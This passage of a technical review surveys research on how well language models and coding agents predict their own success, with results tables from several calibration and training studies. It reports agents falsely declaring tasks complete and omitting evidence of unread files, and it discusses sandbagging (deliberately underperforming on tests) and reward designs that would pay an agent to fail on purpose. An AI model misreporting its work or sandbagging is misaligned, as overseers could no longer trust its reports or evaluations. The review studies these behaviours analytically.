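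Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At a fixed place after the answer, a program reads the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

The confidence $c$ varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can calculate exactly how to change them to reduce the squared error. Each attempt moves $c$ towards its target, even if the model has never produced a confidence near it.

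Like DCPO, CREDO uses a mixed target that pulls the confidence for each attempt towards the model's average success rate on the question. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, but one attempt has a 90% chance of success. With groups of eight attempts, the confidence that scores best for that attempt is 72.5%. Fan and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for less noise. When CREDO trains the answers, it also gives more weight to attempts whose outcomes differ most from the model's confidence.

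| | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, code | ECE, code | AUROC, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.78 | 58.1% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 55.3% | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.22 | 0.85 | 57.6% | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.10 | 0.93 | 60.0% | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The improvement partly carried over to unfamiliar tasks. When Fan and colleagues tested the mathematics models on code, CREDO had an ECE of 0.14, compared with 0.23 for RLCR and 0.33 for DCPO.

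CREDO needed both the two-token readout and the direct training to reach a low ECE. In a single mathematics run, its ECE was 0.09. ECE rose to 0.26 when Fan and colleagues kept the readout but trained it through a reward, and to 0.25 when they kept the direct training but calculated confidence from the probabilities of written digits.

However, most of the calibration gain didn't require changing how the model learned to answer. Fan and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary GRPO and added a separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right. This model had an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.90, close to CREDO's 0.09 and 0.93 in the same run. CREDO had a larger advantage in accuracy, at 75.3% against 70.2%, and its accuracy fell to 72.1% without the extra weight on surprising outcomes.

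## What current agents predict about their own success

Most coding agents predict that they will succeed far more often than they do, and their estimates barely distinguish the tasks they complete from the ones they fail. Today's commercial agents have had a lot of outcome-based training, much of it probably on coding tasks that a program can check. If such training taught agents to predict their own success, the effect would most likely show up in coding.

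These measurements can't isolate the effect of the outcome reward. Developers disclose only part of how they train their agents, and the process mixes imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning, possibly with some reward for accurate confidence. Outside researchers can't test the same agent before and after each stage. They can test whether the finished agent is calibrated, but any miscalibration could come from any part of its training.

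### Estimates for 100 coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing code base and hidden tests check the result. The changes average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success at several points. In the table, each cell below the first row gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

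| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After 50% of the steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% of the steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| Reviewing the finished patch | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
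| Reviewing it for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

All but one of these average estimates exceeded the share of tasks completed. Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77 for the estimates made before the work and in the two kinds of review. An agent that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than all of them.

The hidden tests may explain some of the gap, because they can depend on details an agent can't see. But a calibrated agent would lower its estimates to allow for that.

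Discrimination was also weak, though 100 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. Claude's estimates before the work had an AUROC of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78), so even this result is compatible with guessing. For all three models, the estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews, even though the reviewers had more information. This pattern is only suggestive, because three independent comparisons would all go this way one time in eight if the true AUROCs were equal.

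Kaddour and colleagues think that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. A reviewer who saw the finished patch found its logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

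Estimates fell during the work, most steeply in Claude. Its average was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, but the reviewers of its finished patches gave 61%. A calibrated agent's average estimate can't change like this. The fall was also a poor predictor of failure. GPT's confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks it completed and tasks it failed. Claude's fell by 46 percentage points on tasks it completed and 38 on tasks it failed, so a rule that stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have stopped slightly more of the attempts that would have succeeded. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as it worked.

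Asking a different developer's model wouldn't have helped much. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a small comparison with 25 patches per condition, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

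### Less confidence or better judgment?

Overconfidence fell when reviewers were prompted to find bugs instead of judging whether the patch was correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed had added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. On average, a bug-finding review cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

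Most patches here fail, so a prompt that only made reviewers more pessimistic about every patch would also lower ECE. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't. General pessimism would lower both sets of estimates equally, while finding more bugs should lower them mainly for the broken patches.

GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on working patches (11 points) as on broken ones (12 points). Gemini's fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. This suggests that the prompt helped Gemini and Claude find real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

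For GPT, Platt scaling improved calibration more than the prompt did. This method fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed results, and it reduced the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. However, their AUROC was 0.58, which means the estimates only weakly distinguished successes from failures. Most of the corrected estimates would therefore be close to the overall success rate of 35%, much like Agent A's in the earlier example.

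### Nine paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues first gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Before each attempt, they asked the model for its chance of success and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success, except among Claude models, where overconfidence fell and discrimination appeared to improve from the weakest model to the strongest.

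Their second experiment gave models a chance to learn from their own results without changing their parameters. A model received nine work contracts in turn, each for one Python task. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The prompt included all earlier contracts and the results of the ones the model had accepted.

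The contracts mixed 271 tasks that every model could solve with 193 that every model failed, in equal proportions on average. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing, while a model that predicted every outcome correctly would earn 50 cents per contract. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Leaving out the tasks that only some models could solve probably made it easier to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones than in ordinary work.

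GPT-4.1's stated chances of success and its acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. At the ninth contract, every model still gave itself a better than even chance of success on average.

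Eight results can be strong evidence. A model with a true success rate of 90% would have only about a 0.5% chance of failing four or more of eight contracts, so a model that predicted 90% for itself should lower its estimate sharply after such a run. However, a model got no feedback on whether it could have completed the contracts it declined, so, like people who avoid tasks, it had less chance to correct excessive caution.

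The prompt also instructed models to note every contract they had accepted and failed, and described such failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore tested feedback combined with advice on how to interpret it, and some models made little use of either.

Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) used structured play to calibrate models in *Credence Calibration Game?*, a related method. Barkan and colleagues describe it as adding a summary of a model's past successes and failures to its prompts. With a summary, the model doesn't have to count its failures, so a summary is closer than a raw history to the calibration feedback that helped people.

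### Earning more without judging better

The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more work. They were only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. AUROC rose a little in most models between the first and ninth contracts, didn't improve in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell in several smaller models.

Suppose a model can complete 50 of 100 contracts, and it earns $1 for each one it completes and loses $1 for each one it accepts but fails. It gives itself a 90% chance on 50 contracts, of which it can complete 35, and an 80% chance on the other 50, of which it can complete 15. Both estimates are above 50%, so it accepts every contract and breaks even. If it learns to lower every estimate by 35 points, to 55% and 45%, it accepts only the first 50 contracts and makes $35 − $15 = $20. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases. The original estimates ranked the contracts just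 as well, but they were too high to affect which ones the model accepted.

A model could earn the same $20 without changing its estimates by accepting only contracts to which it gives more than an 85% chance of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour was closer to this, since its acceptance rate fell much further than its stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. Another possible explanation is that the failures, and the advice about them, affected the models' decisions more than their stated estimates. Someone who has learned that they usually succeed at only half the tasks they rate at 80% might keep saying 80% but start turning the work down.

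Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions were rational given their stated chances of success. A model that states a chance of 85% expects to earn 70 cents on a contract, so accepting is rational even if the true chance is 50% and the contract is worth nothing on average. The researchers grouped decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for the threshold in each group that best separated acceptances from refusals. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. A low threshold will fit any model that accepts almost everything, whatever it bases its decisions on, so the result is stronger evidence of rationality for models that declined a substantial share of contracts.

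The second part of their test can't fail. At the threshold $p_T$, a rational agent with wealth $w$ and utility function $u$ is indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}$$

Barkan and colleagues used the first equation to compute each model's utility function. The ratio on the right is positive for every threshold between 0 and 1, so utility calculated this way has to rise with wealth, and the rise is not a sign of rationality, as they took it to be. Their finding of risk aversion is likewise just another way of saying that the thresholds were above 50%. With a threshold of 70%, for example, winning a dollar adds only 43% as much utility as losing one takes away. The only evidence for rational choice is therefore the thresholds themselves, which do support the practical conclusion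 that the models lost money mainly because their estimates were too high.

Overconfidence would also interfere with sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model believes it can solve 90 of 100 problems but can solve only 60 of those 90. To score 50%, it tries to solve 50 of the 90 and deliberately fails the other 50 problems on the test. It gets only about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

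### Estimates after every step

The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested ten models (counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two) on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier. Models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call, then again after submitting. The instructions told them to prioritize accurate estimates over completing the task.

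Most models' estimates did not improve as they became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call.

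The Sonnet models picked up useful information early. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would complete, which raised AUROC. Confidence then rose more slowly on the tasks they would fail, until AUROC fell below its starting value. Several models regained much of their ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted work.

Claude's confidence rose during the work in this experiment and fell in Kaddour and colleagues'. The models, tasks and prompts differed. The working model also assessed itself here, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy assess an unfinished attempt. A working model may count each completed step as progress, while a separate copy may give more weight to what remains undone. In both experiments, the change in average confidence had little relation to the results.

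Barkan and colleagues had also expected reasoning models to do better, because training for reasoning might encourage models to notice and correct mistakes. The reasoning models they tested were comparable to the others or worse in overconfidence and discrimination. The cleanest comparison is GPT-5.1, which they tested with reasoning on and off. Its discrimination was significantly better after submission than at the first step only with reasoning off.

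This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped models state their confidence in answers, apparently by leaving a record of their doubts. In a long coding task, every model can consult a record of commands, errors and test results, so hidden reasoning may add less. The two Claude models with reasoning also had a fairly small limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens.

### Shopping, housework and websites

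Agents are also overconfident outside coding. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on three kinds of task: finding a product in a simulated shop, doing household chores in a text-based world, and using copies of real websites. Two further benchmarks left out details from half of the shopping and household requests to test whether agents would ask about them. The agents stated their confidence at every step.

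GPT-5.1's confidence at the final step was too high on all five benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66 depending on the benchmark and prompt. The size of this error is hard to interpret because the prompts asked for confidence in the action the agent had just chosen, and an agent can be right that its last step was sensible and still fail the task.

Agents' confidence sometimes separated successes from failures much better than it did on code. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on the shopping tasks and 0.85 on household chores, but only 0.42 on the website tasks. An agent can often see whether a mug is on the desk or a product matches its description, but it can't see whether a patch will pass hidden tests.

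A high AUROC doesn't always mean that an agent's confidence is informative, however. Matsnev also scored each attempt with a formula based on the product of the confidences at every step. On household chores, these scores had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94, and scoring each attempt as 1 divided by its number of steps gave one between 0.96 and 0.99. Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, and the formula gives lower scores to attempts with more steps, whatever confidence the agent reports.

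An agent's confidence can also be low either because the task is hard or because the request is vague. In Matsnev's method, agents separately estimated how much the request left unclear, and sought clarification when that estimate was high. This usually made them better at recognising incomplete requests. But their average success rate over all five models and benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% when they stated only their confidence. Matsnev suggests that the extra questions used up reasoning that the task needed, although such a small difference could also be due to chance.

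### Newer agents

More recent agents complete far more of their tasks, so their calibration would look different even if their confidence had not changed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which agents tried to recreate programs without seeing the source code, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passed. An agent's own score estimates expected quality rather than the probability of success, but it can be too high or too low in the same way.

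Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 61%. Both overestimated their scores by about 20 points. Their self-scores had little relation to the results and were high even for failures. In a second round on the same tasks with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82% of the tests on average but still overestimated its scores, with several self-scores in the mid-90s for programs that passed fewer than half. Claude Opus 5 passed 97% and underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points.

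Opus 5's underestimates may mostly reflect better work rather than a change in how it judges that work. Opus 4.8's average self-score must have been about 85%, and Opus 5's would have been similar if it typically underestimated itself by more than 10 points. A model that scores 97% on average also has almost no room to overestimate itself. The PHP interpreter was the only program on which both newer models did very badly. They recognised that something was wrong but not how much, giving themselves about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

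The same agents' time estimates show that a stock answer can look like self-knowledge. Before starting, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its predictions looked good, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its predictions were about four times too long. Neither model's estimates varied much with the time a task took.

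*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested whether ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could recognise correct code. Each piece of wrong code was paired with a correct version that the same model had written for the same request. The ten models then accepted or rejected each piece without knowing who wrote it, and were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

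The lenient and strict reviewers judged code about equally well and differed mainly in how readily they accepted it. For yes-or-no verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong items, the share of correct verdicts equals the AUROC. The reviewers' AUROC therefore averaged 0.53, and the best was no higher than 0.58. Kaddour and colleagues' ordinary reviewers, which used models about a year older, scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

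The newer test was harder in two ways, so agents may have improved even though the figures are similar. Agents had already submitted all the wrong code as finished, so the test left out any mistakes they had caught. The right and wrong versions also answered the same request, so reviewers couldn't use its difficulty as a clue, as they can with an ordinary mix of tasks.

Other studies have looked at what agents report when they stop. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents that declare whether they have completed tasks in simulated personal apps. In 76% of the failures, the agent had declared success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Such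 reports aren't probabilities. An agent that gives a misleading report may wrongly believe that it has finished, or it may have evidence that it hasn't and leave this out. The second must sometimes happen, since the record of the agent's own actions contradicted some of the claims.

Information from outside the model seems to help more than asking it to be careful. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks while varying the instructions, time limit and model size. Agents with more information about how to do a task were better calibrated. Telling agents to verify their answers barely changed how much they verified, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially.

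Cuadron and Gupta found that agents corrected more of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed. Without feedback, agents repaired between 8% and 30% of the tests they had broken or left failing, depending on the model. After a single failure message, they repaired between 28% and 60%. For two models, the researchers repeated the message after each failed repair, but the gains shrank quickly, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the message without that detail.

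## Training agents to predict the outcome of a whole task

Scoring an agent's confidence against the final result of a long task brings its average confidence much closer to its success rate. Agents trained this way also recognise sooner which tasks are too hard for them, but there is little evidence that they get better at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

### One outcome for thirty predictions

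An agent that states its confidence at every step of a 30-step task makes 30 predictions about a single outcome. Every step gets the label of the whole attempt, however good or bad the step was, so a sensible first step counts as a failure if the attempt fails.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) works out what an agent should predict at each step of a task. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, and let $Y$ be the final outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Under the Brier score, the best prediction at step $t$ is $P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, the chance that this attempt will succeed given its history so far. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the value function that PPO trains alongside a language model.

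A network can learn to predict a task's outcome through Monte Carlo learning, which compares the prediction at every step with the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning instead compares each prediction with the next one, and only the last prediction with the outcome. Suppose a robot drops a cup in three training attempts and recovers in one of them. Monte Carlo learning can use only those three outcomes to estimate the chance of success after a drop. Temporal-difference learning can use its estimate for "cup on the floor", which draws on every attempt where a cup was on the floor for any reason. It also directly trains predictions not to rise or fall on average from one step to the next, which calibration requires.

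Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained small separate networks to predict whether robot-control models would succeed. For networks that read a robot model's internal features, temporal-difference learning lowered the Brier score on unfamiliar tasks in five of six model-benchmark combinations, in one case from 0.172 to 0.097. AUROC improved in only three. The method also replaced a cross-entropy loss with squared error, which may explain part of the gain.

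### Counting steps and recognising easy tasks

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used the outcome of the whole task to train an agent's stated confidence. One of the test environments was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The untrained agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, succeeded in 20% of its attempts there, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. If every failed attempt ran to the 30-step limit, the successful ones took about seven steps on average. An agent that reaches step 20 can therefore predict failure from the step count alone.

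Hathidara tested this by scoring each step as the negative of its step number. Over all steps, these scores had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the agent's stated confidence. Matsnev's results on household chores were similar. An agent is right to lose confidence as it runs out of steps, because its chance of success has fallen, but a supervisor can count the steps without asking the agent.

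Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at an easy task, stating 80% confidence each time, and four succeed. It then makes five attempts at a hard task, stating 20% each time, and one succeeds. Its AUROC over all ten attempts is 0.80, although its confidence does not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones within either task.

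Hathidara separates these effects with four versions of AUROC. "Foresight" in the table means noticing that a particular attempt is going well or badly.

| Measure | What it compares | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Difficulty, step number, foresight |
| Between-task | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with the average for its task | Difficulty |
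| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step number, foresight |
| Depth-matched within-task | Steps with the same number, from successful and failed attempts at the same task | Foresight |

The agent in the example has a within-task AUROC of 0.50. Hathidara also computed the measures for the first three steps only, where counting steps is no better than guessing.

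Even an ideal predictor may have a low within-task AUROC early in an attempt. All attempts at a task start from the same description and diverge because of the agent's random choices and their consequences. If a choice at step 10 usually decides the outcome, the predictor cannot reliably tell at step 1 which attempts will succeed.

### A reward for every step

At each step, Hathidara's agent wrote an action and then its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, with no written reasoning. For a confidence $c$, the main version of the reward was

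$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2 + 0.1 \cdot 4c(1-c) + 0.2e$$

where $e$ is 1 if the confidence was in the required format. The middle term favours values near 50% and is there to stop the agent from stating only 0% or 100%. For training on live attempts, the advantage added the attempt's outcome to this reward, each measured against the average for the group:

$$A = (Y - \bar Y) + (r - \bar r)$$

This formula avoids GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cause overconfidence. It also provides a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, because a step with 10% confidence still scores higher than one with 90%.

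Each step has one Brier penalty set against one reward for success, so an agent can't raise its score by failing on purpose. If the penalties were instead added up over an entire attempt, an agent with a 40% chance of success that said so at each of ten steps would on average lose 2.4 in Brier penalties and gain only 0.4 from success. It would score higher by failing deliberately and stating 0% at every step.

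The term that favours 50% makes the reward improper. If the true chance is $p$, the expected reward is highest at

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

An agent that is certain to fail should therefore state 14%, and one that is certain to succeed should state 86%.

### Learning from recorded attempts

In offline training, the agent learned from recordings of its own attempts, made before training, in ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Each example was the beginning of an attempt, labelled with how that attempt ended. The reward was 0.5 for reproducing the recorded action, 0.2 for correct formatting and up to 0.3 for accurate confidence. Nothing the agent wrote could change the outcome, so stating its confidence was closer to forecasting an event than to predicting its own success.

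The table gives the pooled AUROC before and after training. It also shows how well a formula could predict success from the step number and the length of the agent's output, and gives the trained agent's AUROC after Hathidara removed the influence of both.

| | Untrained | Trained | Step number and length | Trained, influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
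| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In all three environments, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence after training were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful attempt.

Part of the improvement came from the agent learning to state a confidence at all. The untrained agent often left it out, and Hathidara counted a missing confidence as 50%. On the steps where the untrained agent did state one, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The trained agent scored about 0.07 and 0.10 higher. The large gain in WebShop is harder to interpret because the main test there included only about 20 steps from successful attempts, and in a separate WebShop comparison of rewards, the untrained agent stated a readable confidence only 8% of the time.

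That comparison tried six ways of scoring confidence, which gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. Training with the task reward alone gave an AUROC of 0.559, close to the untrained agent's 0.502. The task reward was given for copying recorded actions, so this result doesn't show what an outcome reward would do. One of the six scores was based on absolute error, which encourages rounding to 0% or 100%, and its AUROC was about as high as those of the proper scoring rules. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the agents may not have been equally well calibrated.

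The choice of algorithm mattered more. With a reward for ranking attempts correctly, plus the term favouring 50%, RLOO had AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.876 in two runs, and GRPO had 0.613 and 0.676. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a plausible cause. All eight samples in an offline group shared one outcome, and Bereket and Leskovec found that the division does harm in that situation. Hathidara didn't test GRPO without the division. The model trained with PPO never learned to write its confidence in a readable format.

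### Learning from live attempts

Hathidara's online training ran for 120 rounds. In each round, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks from a set of 45 ALFWorld tasks. Four agents trained with versions of the confidence reward. Two versions favoured confidences near 50%, and the other two favoured confidences far from the group's average. A control agent earned reward only for completing the task and using the right format. The table shows results on 128 new tasks. The last column shows what share of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence came from successful attempts. Early steps are the first three of each attempt.

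| | Attempts completed | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Success at highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.419 | 0.250 | 49.3% |
| Control | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.429 | 0.253 | 46.5% |
| Brier, favouring 50% | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.115 | 0.052 | 56.1% |
| Same, successes and failures balanced | 19.7% | 16.3% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 60.9% |
| Brier, favouring spread | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.054 | 0.044 | 63.5% |
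| Same, successes and failures balanced | 20.3% | 8.2% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 65.7% |

The control directly tests an outcome-only reward in a working agent, apart from the small reward for format. The agent's average confidence moved by only 0.1 percentage points, which fits the argument that such a reward puts no consistent pressure on stated confidence. But the agent didn't get better at the tasks either, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to confidence when an agent learns a great deal from its outcomes.

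ECE fell below 0.12 in all four agents trained with a confidence reward, largely because they learned how rarely they succeed. An agent that always stated its overall success rate per step would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. The term favouring 50% probably explains why two of the trained agents stayed overconfident. If about 5% of steps belong to successful attempts, the formula above gives a best average confidence of about 18%, and these two agents averaged 16%.

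### Which tasks, but not which attempts

The AUROC results show more clearly what the agents learned beyond their overall success rate. The last column gives the range for the four agents trained with a confidence reward.

| | Untrained | Control | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
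| Between-task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.685 |

The trained agents improved most clearly at the first step. When Hathidara had the untrained agent always choose its most likely output, it stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks checked. The trained agents stated different confidences for different tasks before seeing the result of any action.

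Within three steps, the untrained agent already ranked tasks well by likelihood of success, and only one of the four trained agents was significantly better at this. The half of the tasks with higher average early confidence had a success rate of about 35% with or without training. Training therefore seems to have helped the agent make a judgment earlier that it would soon have made anyway. This is still useful to a supervisor who wants to stop hopeless attempts before they use up resources.

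Hathidara had decided in advance to judge foresight by the within-task AUROC over the first three steps, and none of the four agents improved significantly on it. The measure only uses tasks with both successful and failed attempts. Each before-and-after comparison had just 7 to 13 such tasks, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Each agent also came from a single training run.

In TextWorld, an agent trained online completed 26% of its attempts, up from 15%. On tasks that had both successes and failures before training and again after it, the agent's within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara describes this as some early foresight emerging, but the average over all tasks with mixed outcomes rose only from 0.476 to 0.506, which is no better than guessing. A control without the confidence reward scored 0.517, so Hathidara doesn't attribute the rise to that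 reward.

Two other tests were inconclusive. A 14-billion-parameter agent's pooled AUROC in ALFWorld rose from 0.697 to 0.729, an increase that could be due to chance. In the live version of WebShop, agents succeeded too rarely for the test to measure their foresight.

### Verdicts after seeing the evidence

Outcome-only training had no consistent effect on how often Zhu's database agents were wrong when they flagged an error, even though seeing the results of their work should have made it easier to judge. The agents saw their query results before judging their work right or wrong, and in the multi-turn version they could take up to six turns.

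Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus of 0.1 to the reward when the final verdict matches the outcome. The bonus applies only for the first two thirds of training, so that the final third can focus on the task. Compared with outcome-only training, RefGRPO cut the share of flagged answers that were correct from 44.4% to 7.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 36.5% to 2.2% in a 3-billion-parameter one.

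However, both models flagged far fewer answers. Zhu reports the accuracy of the answers, the accuracy of the verdicts, and a combined score that gives one point for each correct answer the agent stands by and a tenth of a point for each flag. These three figures are enough to estimate how often each kind of verdict occurred.

| Per 100 multi-turn answers | Wrong answers | Answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
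|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 24.9 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 7B, with bonus | 23.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3B, outcome only | 27.5 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 3B, with bonus | 27.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The bonus nearly eliminated false alarms, but the agents also caught fewer of their mistakes. The larger model caught about one error in 16, compared with one in six without the bonus. The agents may have repaired some queries before finishing instead of flagging them, but the number of wrong answers fell too little for this to explain the whole drop. Zhu measures overconfidence as the error rate among the answers an agent stands by. This rate hardly changed, going from 22.8% to 22.4% in the larger model and from 24.0% to 24.8% in the smaller one.

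A bonus for correct verdicts should produce this result. The agent learns from it only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%, as it would from choosing to accept or decline tasks at equal stakes. On one benchmark, 59% of the answers that the larger model flagged after outcome-only training were correct, so dropping those flags would have increased its bonus.

The verdicts improved more when agents had only one turn. By the same calculation, the smaller model's false alarms fell from about 2.0 to 0.1 per 100 answers, and it still caught between 9 and 10 of its roughly 30 mistakes.

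Zhu also tested whether the single-turn verdicts could replace outcomes as the reward in further training. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% when this training started from a checkpoint trained with the bonus, but only from 68.3% to 68.8% when it started from an outcome-only checkpoint. The outcome-only agent soon approved nearly everything it wrote, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from.

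### Search engines and code interpreters

The effect of training on confidence also depends on the tools an agent uses. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One answered without tools, one had tools but no extra training, and one had been trained with reinforcement learning to use the tools. The table shows their average confidence on questions that all three got wrong.

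| | No tools | Tools, no extra training | Tools, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, with search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, with code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, with code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

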